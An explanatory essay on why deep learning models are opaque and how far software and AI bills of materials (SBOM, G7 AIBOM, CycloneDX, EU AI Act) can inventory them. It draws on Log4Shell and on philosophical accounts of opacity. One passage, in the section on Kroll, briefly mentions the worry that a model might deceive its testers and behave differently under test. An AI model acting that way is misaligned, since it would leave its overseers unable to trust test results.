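# Opacity of deep learning systems and whether their components can be inventoried

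## What does an ingredient list do for software, and what is a trained model made of?

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, with their versions, suppliers and dependencies. Companies and governments use these lists to check whether software they run contains a component with a known flaw. Governments and buyers increasingly ask for an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), which extends the list to models and datasets.

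Deep learning models, the kind behind chatbots and image generators, fit the ingredient-list format badly. Such a model is a network of simple arithmetic operations whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights automatically from data, and there is no agreed way to divide them into parts. People often call these models opaque, meaning that some observer, sometimes even the developer, does not know how or why they produce their outputs. Ingredient lists have a mixed record in ordinary software, and looking at that record first makes it easier to judge whether they can help with this opacity.

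### What an SBOM contains

Parts lists began in factories, and *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) traces them to engineering drawings for weapons in the First World War, when the US War Industries Board was also promoting standard parts. The software format SPDX appeared in 2011, at first to describe packages and their licences, and CycloneDX followed in 2018, designed with security flaws in mind. A US executive order of May 2021 made software bills of materials (SBOMs) a condition for selling software to federal agencies. In the European Union, manufacturers of products with digital elements must supply them by 11 December 2027, according to TechTarget's *Why CISOs should automate SBOM management with AI*.

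The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from thirteen other countries issued the current baseline, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, in July 2026. It replaces a US version from 2021 and sets out seventeen data fields. Eight describe a component: its name, producer, version, licence, identifiers for looking it up in databases, dependency relationship to other components, hash, and the algorithm used to compute the hash. (A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, which changes if any bit of the file changes.) The other nine describe the list itself, including its author, the author's digital signature, and the stage of the software's life at which the author generated the list.

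A component can have subcomponents, which can have their own, and CISA wants the list to include all of them. When a flaw is reported, a buyer who does not find the faulty component on the list should be able to conclude that the product is safe from it. An author who leaves out a piece of information has to say whether it is unknown or being withheld.

These rules apply to AI software as well, but the document adds no fields for it and instead points to separate guidance from the G7 countries. Authors may leave out files that are not code, and a file of weights is arguably not code. Read literally, the rules could therefore allow a list to meet the minimum while omitting the most important file in an AI product. CISA probably does not intend this, since it counts AI systems among possible components.

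### From flaw to fix: Log4Shell

The standard example of why software needs an ingredient list is Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to log what they do. The fullest account of the episode is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the first inquiry by a panel that the US government set up to study major cyber incidents.

In July 2013 a volunteer contributed a feature that let Log4j fetch data from any directory server while it wrote a log message. Anyone who could get a chosen string of text into the log, for example by typing it into a login form, could make the program download code from their own server and run it. By 2021 developers had built Log4j into thousands of other packages.

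On 24 November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit that supports Log4j. News of it appeared on Chinese social media on 9 December. The next day Apache released a corrected version, 2.15.0, and published the flaw's identifier, CVE-2021-44228. US government analysts gave it a severity score of 10.0, the highest possible.

An organisation with good SBOMs can then search them for the faulty component. For example, a hospital may never have chosen Log4j, but its billing program contains a reporting library that uses it. The hospital searches its SBOMs for any version of Log4j 2 before 2.15.0, and the nested entries link Log4j to the library and the library to the billing program. A security advisory from the vendor may then narrow the result, since a product can contain a faulty component without giving an attacker a way to reach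 the fault. If the billing program is at risk, the vendor issues a new release with the corrected Log4j and an updated SBOM, and the hospital installs it.

That is the intended use, but SBOMs did not work that way when the Log4j flaw emerged in December 2021. No list of Log4j's users existed, so organisations had to search their own systems, and one US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on the response. The Cyber Safety Review Board spoke with groups representing organisations that already used SBOMs, and none reported having used one to find Log4j. The Board pointed to inconsistent field descriptions, missing version information and a lack of automation. Sceptics can fairly object that SBOMs did not help in a case their advocates often mention. But the first official minimum for SBOMs was only five months old at the time, and the 2026 revision tries to fix the same faults. Whether it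 has succeeded may only become clear when another flaw on the scale of Log4j appears.

Replacing the vulnerable copies was also messy, because researchers found further flaws and Apache released versions 2.16.0, 2.17.0 and 2.17.1 before the year ended. Some organisations could not upgrade at once and instead deleted JndiLookup.class, the file that held the faulty feature. In July 2022 the Board found that many organisations had still not finished patching, and it expected vulnerable copies to remain for perhaps a decade or longer.

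### Four conditions for a useful parts list

Even this untidy procedure relies on some facts about software that are easy to take for granted:

- One can separate the parts and name them. "Log4j 2.14.1" picks out a definite set of files.
- A part is the same wherever it occurs. Copies of one release in a bank and in a game server match, so a single warning serves both.
- One can know a part's effect from the part. Apache's developers could read the source code and work out what an attacker might do with it, without examining thousands of products.
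- One can replace a faulty part and leave the rest alone.

These conditions come from the Log4j case, not from any standard, and ordinary software meets them only roughly. Programmers copy code from other projects, which blurs the boundaries of a part; CISA recommends that they track such code as if it were a separate component. Attackers could exploit Log4j's flaw only where a certain setting was on, so the effect depended only partly on the part itself. Every upgrade could also break the system around it.

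In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon (1962) offered a theory of why some complex systems are easy to divide into parts. He called a system nearly decomposable when the interactions within its subsystems are strong and those between subsystems are weak, though not negligible. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated walls between rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. Heat flows quickly between cubicles that share a partition, slowly if at all through a wall between rooms, and not directly between cubicles that don't touch. If the cubicles start at random temperatures, each room settles at its own average within hours, almost regardless of its neighbours, and the whole building evens out over days. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to describe what happens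 next. In general, each subsystem of a nearly decomposable system behaves almost independently in the short run and depends on the others only in aggregate in the long run.

Simon also argued that such systems should be common, using a parable about two watchmakers. Both make watches of 1,000 parts, and the telephone keeps interrupting them. Tempus's unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger subassembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Tempus finishes a watch without interruption with probability 0.99^1000, about 44 in a million. Hora finishes a subassembly without interruption with probability 0.99^10, about nine in ten. Allowing for Hora's extra assemblies and the work each man loses at an interruption,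 Tempus needs roughly 4,000 times as long per watch. Complex things therefore have time to form mostly when they have stable intermediate parts. But Simon allowed another explanation for why we see so many such systems, which is that complex systems without this structure may exist and "to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding."

Software may be less neatly decomposable than it looks. Konrad Hinsen, in a blog post on Simon's essay, objects that the architecture Simon described is not common in software and that today's development tools do not seem to support it. Log4Shell gives his objection some support. Text from a stranger passed through a logging component and ended up running as code, a strong interaction across a boundary that people had assumed was secure. If Hinsen is right, a parts list can be useful even for a system that is not neatly decomposable,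 as long as its parts have fixed names and someone can replace them, which somewhat lowers the bar an AI system must meet for a parts list to be useful.

### How training produces a model

A neural network takes in text or an image as numbers and turns them into other numbers. The first layer multiplies the inputs by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function to the sums, and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. Programmers write the code for this and choose the architecture, which is the number of layers, their width and how they connect. The architecture fixes the number of weights but not their values. The values start out random, so the output is noise at first.

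Training makes the output less bad in very small steps. For a language model the data is text. The training program shows the network a passage up to some point, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every next word fragment). The program then looks up the word that really came next and computes an error, the loss *L* = −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to that word. With *p* = 0.01 the loss is about 4.6, and with *p* = 0.5 it is about 0.7. For each weight *w* the program works out how the loss would change if the weight rose slightly, and it moves the weight a little the other way:

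*w*(new) = *w*(old) − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here η, the learning rate, is a small number that the developer chooses. If a weight stands at 0.500, the slope ∂*L*/∂*w* is 2 and η is 0.001, the new value is 0.498. In an ordinary network one step can adjust every weight at once, usually on the average loss over a batch of examples. The program then takes the next batch, and goes on for thousands or millions of steps. (Real training programs use refinements of this rule, but the principle is the same.)

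A finished weight is therefore its random starting value plus the sum of all the adjustments it received, one for each batch of data. The size and direction of each adjustment depend on the values of all the weights at that moment, and so on every earlier batch. No step stores an example in its own location. A second run on the same data and code, but from different random starting values, normally ends with different weights throughout and a file with a different hash.

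Simon's watchmakers are also a limited guide here because they add parts one at a time, whereas a network has all its weights from the first step and training changes them together. His argument gives no particular reason to expect stable subassemblies in a trained network or to rule them out.

Few organisations train a large model from scratch. A developer first trains a base model on broad data, which for a language model is typically a large share of the public web along with books and program code. That developer, or someone else who has obtained the weights, can then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set, such as example questions with good answers or medical records. Fine-tuning uses the same kind of procedure but starts from the base model's weights instead of random ones, and it produces a new set of weights. A company can fine-tune a model that another company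 had already fine-tuned from a third company's base model, so models have ancestors, much as software has dependencies. The resemblance is imperfect because Log4j remains in the hospital's billing program as files an engineer can find and delete, whereas a fully fine-tuned model contains its base model only in the sense that all its weights started from the base model's values.

### Three different lists

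An ingredient list for an AI product could cover what went into training, what is inside the trained network, or the rest of the deployed system. Applying the same standard to each gives a different result.

Training inputs are the easiest to name. Zhang and colleagues mention architecture, datasets, the training process and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). Datasets, and usually base models, are sets of files, so they can have names, versions and hashes, and two developers can check that they hold the same copy. But inspecting a document doesn't reveal its effect on a model, because that effect also depends on the rest of the data and the order in which the training program processed it. Deleting a poisoned or unlawful document from the dataset also doesn't change the trained weights. The obvious remedy is to train again without it, which is very expensive for a large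 model.

Inside the network, all four conditions are in doubt, starting with whether there are parts at all. The weights are parts in a trivial sense, since each has a position and a value, and a program can print them all. A model with seven billion weights, at two bytes each, fills a 14-gigabyte file. But that inventory is useless to a buyer because a single weight means nothing by itself. Simon described the general problem, in which one may know the parts and the laws of their interaction and still find it "not a trivial matter to infer the properties of the whole." A useful list would need larger units. Researchers have proposed some, notably features, which are properties of the input that a network represents internally. It is still unclear whether such units have firm boundaries, recur from one model to the next, have predictable effects and can be replaced.

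Besides the model, an AI system includes code libraries, instructions that the developer places before the user's text (the system prompt), filters, databases the system searches, and tools such as a web browser. These parts most resemble ordinary software, and much of this material is ordinary software. A flaw like Log4Shell can turn up in any of the libraries, and an SBOM is as useful there as it is for other software. It is harder to be sure that a component has stayed the same when it runs on someone else's servers, since the provider can alter a hosted model or a database and keep the name. CISA concedes that frequent changes already make SBOMs hard to apply to cloud software. A prompt's effect is also uncertain because it depends on the model that processes it, and the same prompt may have different results with a different model. A developer can replace the prompt or the model in minutes,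 but then has to test the whole system again.

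## In what sense are deep learning systems opaque?

People will still call a model opaque even if its developer publishes every weight. Some mean that companies keep secrets. Others mean that even an expert with access to every file can't explain why the model gave a particular answer. An ingredient list is a natural remedy for secrecy, so its value depends a good deal on how much opacity remains when nothing is kept secret.

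### Opaque to whom, and about what

Philosophers most often cite the definition in Humphreys (2008), *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly everything that bears on whether the result deserves belief. It is essentially opaque if the person could never know them all, given the kind of being they are. What counts as relevant varies, since one mathematician may need a step of a proof that another finds too trivial to mention. Greif points out in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that people also want different things from a system, and often there is no common standard of relevance.

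The hospital in the Log4Shell example only needed to know whether its billing program contained an old version of Log4j, and its staff could have learned that from a good SBOM without reading the program's code. A patient who wants to know why a model flagged her scan needs different information. Humphreys's standard is also very strict, because the word "all" in it makes a pocket calculator opaque to most of its users. A buyer therefore learns little from hearing that a system is opaque unless they also know who is asking and what that person wants to know.

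Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning comes from something other than the observer's limits. But an ingredient list has to serve human readers, so their limits matter here even if he is right.

Jenna Burrell looked at causes instead. In a 2016 article, *How the machine "thinks"*, she named three, which Philosophical Disquisitions' *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016) goes through with examples:

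- Secrecy. Google hides the details of PageRank, its method for ranking web pages, from competitors and from site owners who would game the rankings. A change in the law could end this, or auditors could inspect the system for the public, much as regulators inspect medicines.
- Lack of technical literacy. Most people affected by a program could not read its source code if they had it. Better teaching would help, and so would journalists who can translate.
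- A mismatch between how the machine works and how people reason. Nothing in training obliges a program to arrive at rules that a person can follow. New laws and better schools do not remove this one.

Ingredient lists work mainly against secrecy, including the common trade secrecy about training data.

### What full publication leaves unknown

Suppose a developer publishes everything about a language model with seven billion weights: the training data in the order it was used, the training code, the random starting values and the final weights. A user types "The capital of Australia is" and the model adds "Canberra". If the model is still opaque to an expert who has all these files, the reason isn't secrecy or a lack of expertise.

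In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes between knowing which algorithm a system follows (functional transparency), how its code carries out that algorithm (structural transparency), and what happened when a particular machine ran it on particular data (run transparency). Having one does not guarantee the others. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, and nobody would find that error by reading the program.

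With the published model, knowledge of the run can be almost complete. The expert can repeat the prompt and record every intermediate number. The learning algorithm is there to read in the training code. What the expert lacks is the learned algorithm, the procedure that the finished weights carry out. More exactly, the expert does not have:

- a rule, short enough to use, that predicts the model's answers without running it;
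- an account of how much each part of the network contributed to "Canberra";
- a way to tell, short of trying it, whether some rewording of the question would bring out "Sydney";
- a record of which documents made the weights what they are, despite having all the documents.

Researchers have methods that recover some of this, with varying success, but the published files do not contain it.

Every operation a deep learning system performs can be read. One might be 0.02 × 1.5 = 0.03, and the next adds 0.03 to a running total. To produce one token (a word or fragment of a word), an ordinary network uses each weight in about one multiplication and one addition, so a network with seven billion weights performs about 14 billion operations. This count omits some smaller steps, and certain models use only part of their weights for each token. Someone who checked one operation per second, day and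 night, would need about 440 years to finish a single token, and would have confirmed only that the arithmetic was correct.

Creel argues that checking each step of a long program by hand might take more than a lifetime, and that even with unlimited time the reader would still not understand how the steps work together. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a similar problem. A computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water would produce "a mountain of computer tape", and it is not clear how anyone would find the water's temperature or turbulence in it. Physicists already had those concepts, whereas researchers studying a neural network also have to work out which concepts to look for.

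The 14 billion readable operations cover one token after one prompt, whereas the Log4j developers could describe their flaw in one sentence that covered every affected program and every malicious string, including strings nobody had tried yet.

### Which property of a network is responsible?

In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2024) examines which of the properties that people blame for networks' opacity are enough to cause it. He distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is opaque in its inference if experts who inspect it can't say why, in general, it gives the output it does for an input. It is opaque in its training if they can't say how, in general, the data produced its weights.

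His test is to take a model that people understand, add one property, and see whether they still understand it. One of his starting points is a small decision tree, which is a set of nested if-then rules. The other is a small Naive Bayes classifier, which might judge whether a film review is positive by treating each word as a separate piece of evidence. He considers five properties:

| Property | What it means | Enough for opacity of inference? | Enough for opacity of training? |
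|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Very many weights | Yes | No |
| Continuity | Calculates with continuous values, not just discrete categories | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | Outputs are not simple weighted sums of inputs | No | No |
| Instrumentality | Internal quantities have no defined meaning | No | No |
| Incrementality | Learns from one small batch after another | No | Yes, unless the method guarantees the same result in any order |

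Simple counterexamples suggest that neither nonlinearity nor continuity is enough to make a system opaque. A decision tree that puts red cylinders and blue boxes in one class, and blue cylinders and red boxes in the other, is nonlinear but easy to follow. Naive Bayes calculates with probabilities, which are continuous, but a small version is easy to understand. Søgaard compares internal quantities without a defined meaning to a scientist's shorthand, such as using mass to stand for volume times density.

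Size alone can make a model's decisions hard to follow, but it does not hide where the numbers came from. If a short review has four positive words and two negative ones, its classification is easy to explain. As reviews get longer, the list of words that outweigh other words grows until nobody can keep it in mind, and a decision tree with a million nested conditions is just as hard to follow. Yet each probability in an enormous Naive Bayes classifier is still a simple statistic that one can count from the data.

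Søgaard argues that learning in batches makes even a network with only two weights opaque in its training, because thousands or millions of examples may have changed each weight in turn and the developer usually has no record of their order. The exception in the table covers methods such as ID5R, which builds a decision tree step by step but ends with the same tree whatever the order of the examples.

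Søgaard says he has found no small model in the literature that is opaque in its inference, whatever its other properties. This is his reply to the possible objection that the properties cause opacity in combination, though he admits that he can't prove size is the only cause.

His argument about size seems right, but by his definition a model can be opaque and still easy to inventory. A Naive Bayes classifier with a billion entries would be an example. Each entry belongs to a named word and adds a fixed amount to the log score whatever the other words are, and an engineer can correct one entry without changing the others. In a neural network of the same size, a weight's effect depends on many other weights. Size explains why nobody can take in the whole model, but this dependence is the bigger obstacle to an inventory.

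The philosopher John Zerilli makes a related distinction. He holds that a large linear model can be inspected piece by piece even when nobody can survey it all at once. Søgaard rejects this because some nonlinear models are easy to inspect too. That is a good objection to making linearity the criterion, but a weaker one to the underlying idea that a system can be too big to survey and still have parts one can understand separately.

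Publication reduces the opacity of training more than that of inference. In Søgaard's view, what led a network to its weights is inaccessible only without the training history, which the imagined developer has released. The remaining problem is again size. If training took a million batches, seven billion weights received up to seven quadrillion adjustments. Recording the data order and the starting values would be easy and would help anyone who could afford to repeat the training, but it would not show what effect a given document had.

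### "Grown more than they are built"

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei quotes Chris Olah, with whom he co-founded the AI company Anthropic, as saying that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Amodei contrasts them with ordinary software such as a food delivery app, which lets customers tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function. When a model summarises a financial document, nobody wrote the rule by which it picks one word over another. Developers set the starting conditions, much as a gardener chooses the species, water, light and trellis, but the detailed structure that forms is hard to predict and hard to explain afterwards.

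A neural network's weights are grown through training rather than written by programmers, but the finished network may still have parts, just as a plant grows and has roots, stems and leaves. Ordinary software gets its parts list almost automatically during construction, because a programmer decides to include a component such as Log4j and a file records the decision. Nobody chose the internal parts of a neural network, so if it has any, researchers must discover them, and they have no design document to check their findings against.

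Amodei has a commercial interest in the subject, since Anthropic sells AI models and he hopes research into their internals will give it an advantage. He does not think the opacity is permanent, and would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years researchers will have a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced models.

### Is anything hidden?

One objection is that a network is not opaque, since a computer can print every step of its computation. Søgaard largely agrees. He thinks the computation is too complex for people to grasp but not really a black box, and that doctors are more opaque. In his example, a doctor named Mary has by chance seen sleep apnea only in patients with bushy eyebrows, and she diagnoses it in Eric, who also has them. Neither Mary nor a medical board can establish whether the eyebrows influenced her, because introspection is unreliable and no record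 exists of the experiences that shaped her judgement.

The objection is right that calling a model a black box is misleading once its developer has published it. An engineer can then copy the network, rerun it and change one number to see what happens, none of which is possible with Mary. But opacity in Humphreys's sense is a lack of knowledge, so a model can be opaque even when nothing about it is hidden.

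In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, the computer scientist Joshua Kroll (2018) argues that "no system is wholly inscrutable", because people can understand a system through its purpose, its design, and tests of its inputs, outputs and results, without tracing its mechanism. For example, a lending model might learn that well-dressed applicants repay their loans. Reviewers should reject that model because clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, and they don't need to know which weights were involved. Kroll thinks that organisations choose inscrutability when they deploy systems they have not properly tested, and that calling the consequences unforeseeable excuses them in advance. He compares this to medicine, where doctors can't foresee every outcome but must still meet a standard of care.

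This is a useful corrective, and in the lending case a list of the model's inputs would be enough to raise concern. It works less well for a chatbot, which accepts any text and has no single purpose to test against. Kroll accepts that learned systems are generally hard to understand at the level of mechanism, but he and Amodei disagree about whether that understanding is necessary. Amodei worries that a model might deceive its testers, which would make good behaviour in a test weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Kroll's approach is probably sufficient for many narrow systems, but a general-purpose model that might behave differently under test is a harder case.

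### Are climate models any better?

Amodei overstates the case when he calls the lack of understanding of AI "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Humphreys traces computations whose details nobody can follow to the 1940s, when scientists first ran simulations on electronic computers. Crooked Timber (2026) points out that people have long recognised such processes in minds and societies, where one can see what goes in and what comes out but little in between. Much conventional software is opaque too. Large teams assemble it from older code, and according to Philosophical Disquisitions, experts can fail to understand the result.

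Climate models are the best-studied case. Creel, following the philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg, describes how scientists build them by adding submodels for clouds, oceans, ice and vegetation over many years. To make the submodels work together, programmers insert kludges, local fixes with no theoretical justification. These can change what the whole program computes, which makes it difficult to tell which submodel made a result right or wrong. Even an accurate list of the submodels would therefore leave out much of what determines the forecast.

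Climate models can also be opaque, and a list of their parts can also fail to explain their behaviour. But even after many ad hoc fixes, a climate model has the advantage that someone wrote its cloud submodel to represent clouds. Knowing what code is meant to do helps scientists find errors in it, as an example Creel gives from cosmology shows. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey implemented the same model with two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, and compared the results. Because both programs were meant to calculate the same thing, the comparison exposed coding errors that cosmologists had not known about. If two language models give different answers to a question, one of them may be wrong about the world, but both may still be working exactly as their training left them.

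Greif reports that the philosopher Florian Boge describes this difference as one between not knowing how a model operates and not knowing what it represents. Boge regards the second as characteristic of machine learning. Søgaard doubts that any kind of opacity is unique to neural networks, since other large learned models have the same problem. Greif adds that the basic operations of any computer model represent nothing by themselves, so even a climate program has meaning only at a higher level. That level is enough for a parts list, though. A climate scientist can point to the cloud code, ask a colleague what it is for, and swap in a better version. With a neural network, someone first has to find out whether it contains anything that corresponds to a cloud submodel.

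## What do AI ingredient lists record, and how complete are they?

Governments now recommend ingredient lists for AI models, although researchers have not settled whether a neural network has internal parts. The lists cover facts about a model other than its weights: who trained it, which file contains it, what data went into it and what software runs it. Developers usually know these facts, so a good list could remove much of the secrecy around a model. But most lists are sparse, because developers withhold some facts and others are in documents that the list-making software doesn't read.

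### The G7 list

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, which is not legally binding. Companies that follow it should supply the AI list in addition to an ordinary software bill of materials, because an AI system is also software.

The agencies call each field an element and sort the elements into seven clusters:

| Cluster | Elements | What it covers |
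|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The list itself: its author, signature, version, date and format, the tool that produced it, and how components relate to each other |
| System | 9 | The whole product: its producer, its components, how data moves between them, and its intended use |
| Models | 13 | Each model in the system |
| Datasets | 10 | Data that developers used at any stage of a model's life, including testing |
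| Infrastructure | 2 | Software that the system needs to run, and a link to a separate hardware list |
| Security | 4 | Protective measures, certifications, the producer's security policy, and links to known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Results of security tests, and operating figures such as uptime |

That makes 50 elements. Friedman and Leiserson (2026) count 48 but don't show how in *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. The total means little anyway, because one element may hold a version number and another a description of every security measure in the product.

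Seven of the thirteen model elements identify the model: name, identifier, version, date of the last update, producer, hash, and hash algorithm. A model can have several producers, for example when one company trained the base model and another fine-tuned it. CISA's general rules leave it unclear whether a list should cover the weights file at all. The agencies help clarify this by giving the hash of the weights as an example.

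The other six elements describe the model:

- The description covers its capabilities, known limitations, software dependencies and lineage, which includes any model that the developer fine-tuned or distilled to make it. (Distillation trains one model to imitate another.)
- Properties include the architecture, the number of weights and the hyperparameters.
- Input-output properties include whether the model handles text, images or sound, and how much text it can take in at once.
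- Training properties name the methods, from the first training on broad data to later stages such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings steer the model.
- The licence element also has room to say whether the weights, architecture, data or training process are open.
- External references link to papers and model cards. A model card is a document, usually by the developer, about a model's purpose, data, tests and limits.

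Suppose the developer of the model that completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" filled in all thirteen elements. The record would identify the exact file and give the model's size, its training methods and the models it was derived from. Someone who had only the record still could not tell whether the model would answer "Sydney" to a reworded question, because no element describes what the weights compute. The closest elements are the known limitations in the description, the security test results and the links to known vulnerabilities, all of which require somebody to try the model and report what happened.

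An SBOM entry for Log4j lets a buyer match a product to a warning without describing what Log4j does, and a model's hash could do the same. If testers find that a set of weights reveals personal data, every buyer whose list includes that hash can find out quickly. But testers have to discover the fault by experiment. Fine-tuning also changes the hash, so buyers can't match fine-tuned versions to the warning unless their lists also record which model each version came from.

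Lineage is therefore one of the most useful things on the list, but the agencies don't give it its own model element. A developer can describe it as free text in the description, or use the metadata element for relationships to record that one component largely derives from another. Programs can easily search only the relationships element.

### The data fields

The ten dataset elements start with the dataset's name, identifier and hash. The description gives the dataset's purpose, such as initial training, fine-tuning or evaluation, and may include whether the dataset is public. The content element covers subject and format, such as medical records or audio. The sensitivity element covers personal, copyrighted, financial or national security data. Datasets, like models, also have a licence element.

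Provenance is the most detailed of the ten elements. It covers which organisations contributed data, how the data was collected (for example, by crawling the web or through a commercial agreement), how it was cleaned and labelled, and, if it is synthetic, how it was generated. The dependencies element combines the software used to make the dataset with any older dataset from which the new one largely derives.

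Some of the information these lists record suits tables of numbers better than text. The examples of statistical properties are the mean, variance, median, mode, range and skewness. These are informative for the incomes in a file of loan applications but hard to apply to a few billion web pages.

None of the ten elements covers each dataset's share of the training mix or the order in which the training program used the examples, though both affect the weights. Developers can add this information, since the agencies describe their list as a minimum. But a complete G7 record would not be enough for someone else to repeat the training, even if they could obtain every dataset in it.

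The agencies also considered an element recording how much an AI system can decide on its own, which would help a security team judge how much damage an attacker could do by taking over the system. They left it out because countries may deal with autonomy in different ways, including through safety rules. The omission seems a real loss for buyers of AI agents, which can act through other software without a person approving each step.

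### How a program stores the record

Like SBOMs, AI ingredient lists are meant for programs to read, but the G7 agencies don't require a particular file format. The two main SBOM formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can now both describe models and datasets.

CycloneDX lists a model as a component of type "machine-learning-model" and records its name, version and licence in the same fields it uses for a code library. A block called the model card holds information specific to models, such as training datasets, hyperparameters and technical limitations. A list of external references links to the paper, the source code and the download page. SPDX 3.0 added an AI profile that can describe AI components and record the relationships between them.

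Friedman and Leiserson think both formats have made significant progress, but they point out that not every kind of data is easy for a machine to process. A program can easily compare two hashes, but if one developer writes that a model "may be unreliable on legal questions" and another writes "general domain use only", a person has to decide whether they mean the same thing.

### A shorter list, and what developers keep secret

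Friedman and Leiserson support AIBOMs but object to the G7 list, partly because a voluntary list can hardly set a minimum standard. This is their weaker objection, since buyers can make a voluntary list binding by writing it into a contract, and the memo's own proposal is also voluntary. Their stronger objection is that some elements are open-ended. Two honest vendors could fill in "security controls" so differently that a buyer could not compare them. Friedman and Leiserson also say that the agencies did not build the list on input from the wider community of software makers and users.

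Their alternative starts with eighteen fields, in addition to a full SBOM of the system. Nine describe a dataset: name, version or date, location, integrity check (such as a hash), sensitivity, licence, supplier, creator, and supporting documents. Nine describe a model: name, version, identifiers, integrity check, licence, supplier, original creator, lineage, and supporting documents. Lineage has its own field here, but the list omits architecture and training method, so it contains even less about the model than the G7's.

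They would postpone five more fields until people agree on how to fill them in: the model's role in the system, and a dataset's original sources, lineage, country of origin and processing history. Developers often assemble data from many countries, for example, and so cannot name a single country of origin. Postponing these fields makes the first version achievable, but the four data fields are among the most informative for someone who wants to know what a model learned from.

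AI ingredient lists are incomplete partly for technical reasons and partly because many makers of the largest commercial models treat their training data and lineage as trade secrets. Buyers will often find these fields empty for the most widely used models. Friedman and Leiserson would keep the fields anyway and have suppliers mark each gap as a "known unknown". Suppliers would use the same label for data of uncertain origin or a model modified by an unidentified person.

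This modest proposal is probably a good one, because a blank field could mean that nobody asked, while an explicit gap shows the buyer where the risk is. The label would be more useful if it kept CISA's distinction between unknown and withheld information, since a buyer can press a supplier for withheld information or ask to see it in confidence, but can't obtain information that nobody recorded, even by contract.

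Developers have understandable reasons for secrecy. Collecting and filtering data costs money, and a rival who knew how it was done could skip much of the work. Disclosure also carries legal risk. *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026), a study of what developers of code-writing models disclose, mentions lawsuits over training on copyrighted works and a case over code from public repositories. The people who bring such cases would say that this legal risk is exactly why they need the information. As a compromise for some buyers, Friedman and Leiserson suggest that a European company worried about privacy law could ask for an attestation or an outside assessment that the data met certain conditions, without seeing the data sources.

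They also concede that an AIBOM "cannot fully capture the state or behavior" of a system at a given moment. An agent may use outside tools and databases that change after the list is finished, and some agents exist only for one task.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act does not require an AIBOM, but it does require developers of high-risk AI systems to prepare technical documentation. According to Friedman and Leiserson, the contents listed in Annex IV of the Act include the system's architecture, its software components, how the developer trained it, the training datasets and their provenance, and the testing procedures. Much of this overlaps with the G7 list, and Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that following the guidance could help companies meet at least some of the Act's obligations. However, the documentation is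 mainly for regulators, while an ingredient list is meant to accompany the product.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them shortly before that date, so the Act's strongest requirement for a parts description is not yet binding. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

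Article 53 of the Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training. This duty has applied to new models put on the EU market since August 2025, and developers of models that were on the market earlier have until August 2027 to comply. The summary can be much less detailed than a list of datasets with hashes, since developers can name the main collections and describe the rest in prose. A publisher may learn from it that a developer crawled news sites, but a buyer can't use it to check whether a particular poisoned file was in the training data.

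### What a program finds on Hugging Face

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, tested how much of such a list could be filled in today for models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They collected records of 2.9 million models and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. For each of these, they ran a free tool from OWASP, a software security non-profit. The tool reads the model's page, including its model card, configuration and links, and turns what it finds into a CycloneDX file.

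It then scores the result out of 100. There are five categories, and a model's points in each are the share of fields with something in them multiplied by the category's weight. The averages were:

| Category | Maximum points | Share of fields present | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% | 8.0 |
| Basic component information | 20 | 81.75% | 16.4 |
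| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.9 |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 6.8 |

The average points add up to 57.0. The tool then applies a penalty when too many important fields are missing, which lowers the mean score to 54.31.

The scale is generous, so a score of 54 makes a list look more complete than it is. Every model gets 20 points, however little its developer has published, because the four required fields describe only the file that the tool has just written. These fields are the format's name, its version, a serial number and the version of the list. Scores for all 97,940 models ranged from 46.60 to 68.70. The 19.51% for model cards is a better guide to what a user can learn, because that category contains the datasets, the limitations and the safety information.

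Some of the individual fields look like this:

| Field | Models with an entry | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | 71,640 | 73.14% |
| Datasets | 38,542 | 39.35% |
| Hyperparameters | 24,884 | 25.40% |
| Technical limitations | 16,393 | 16.74% |
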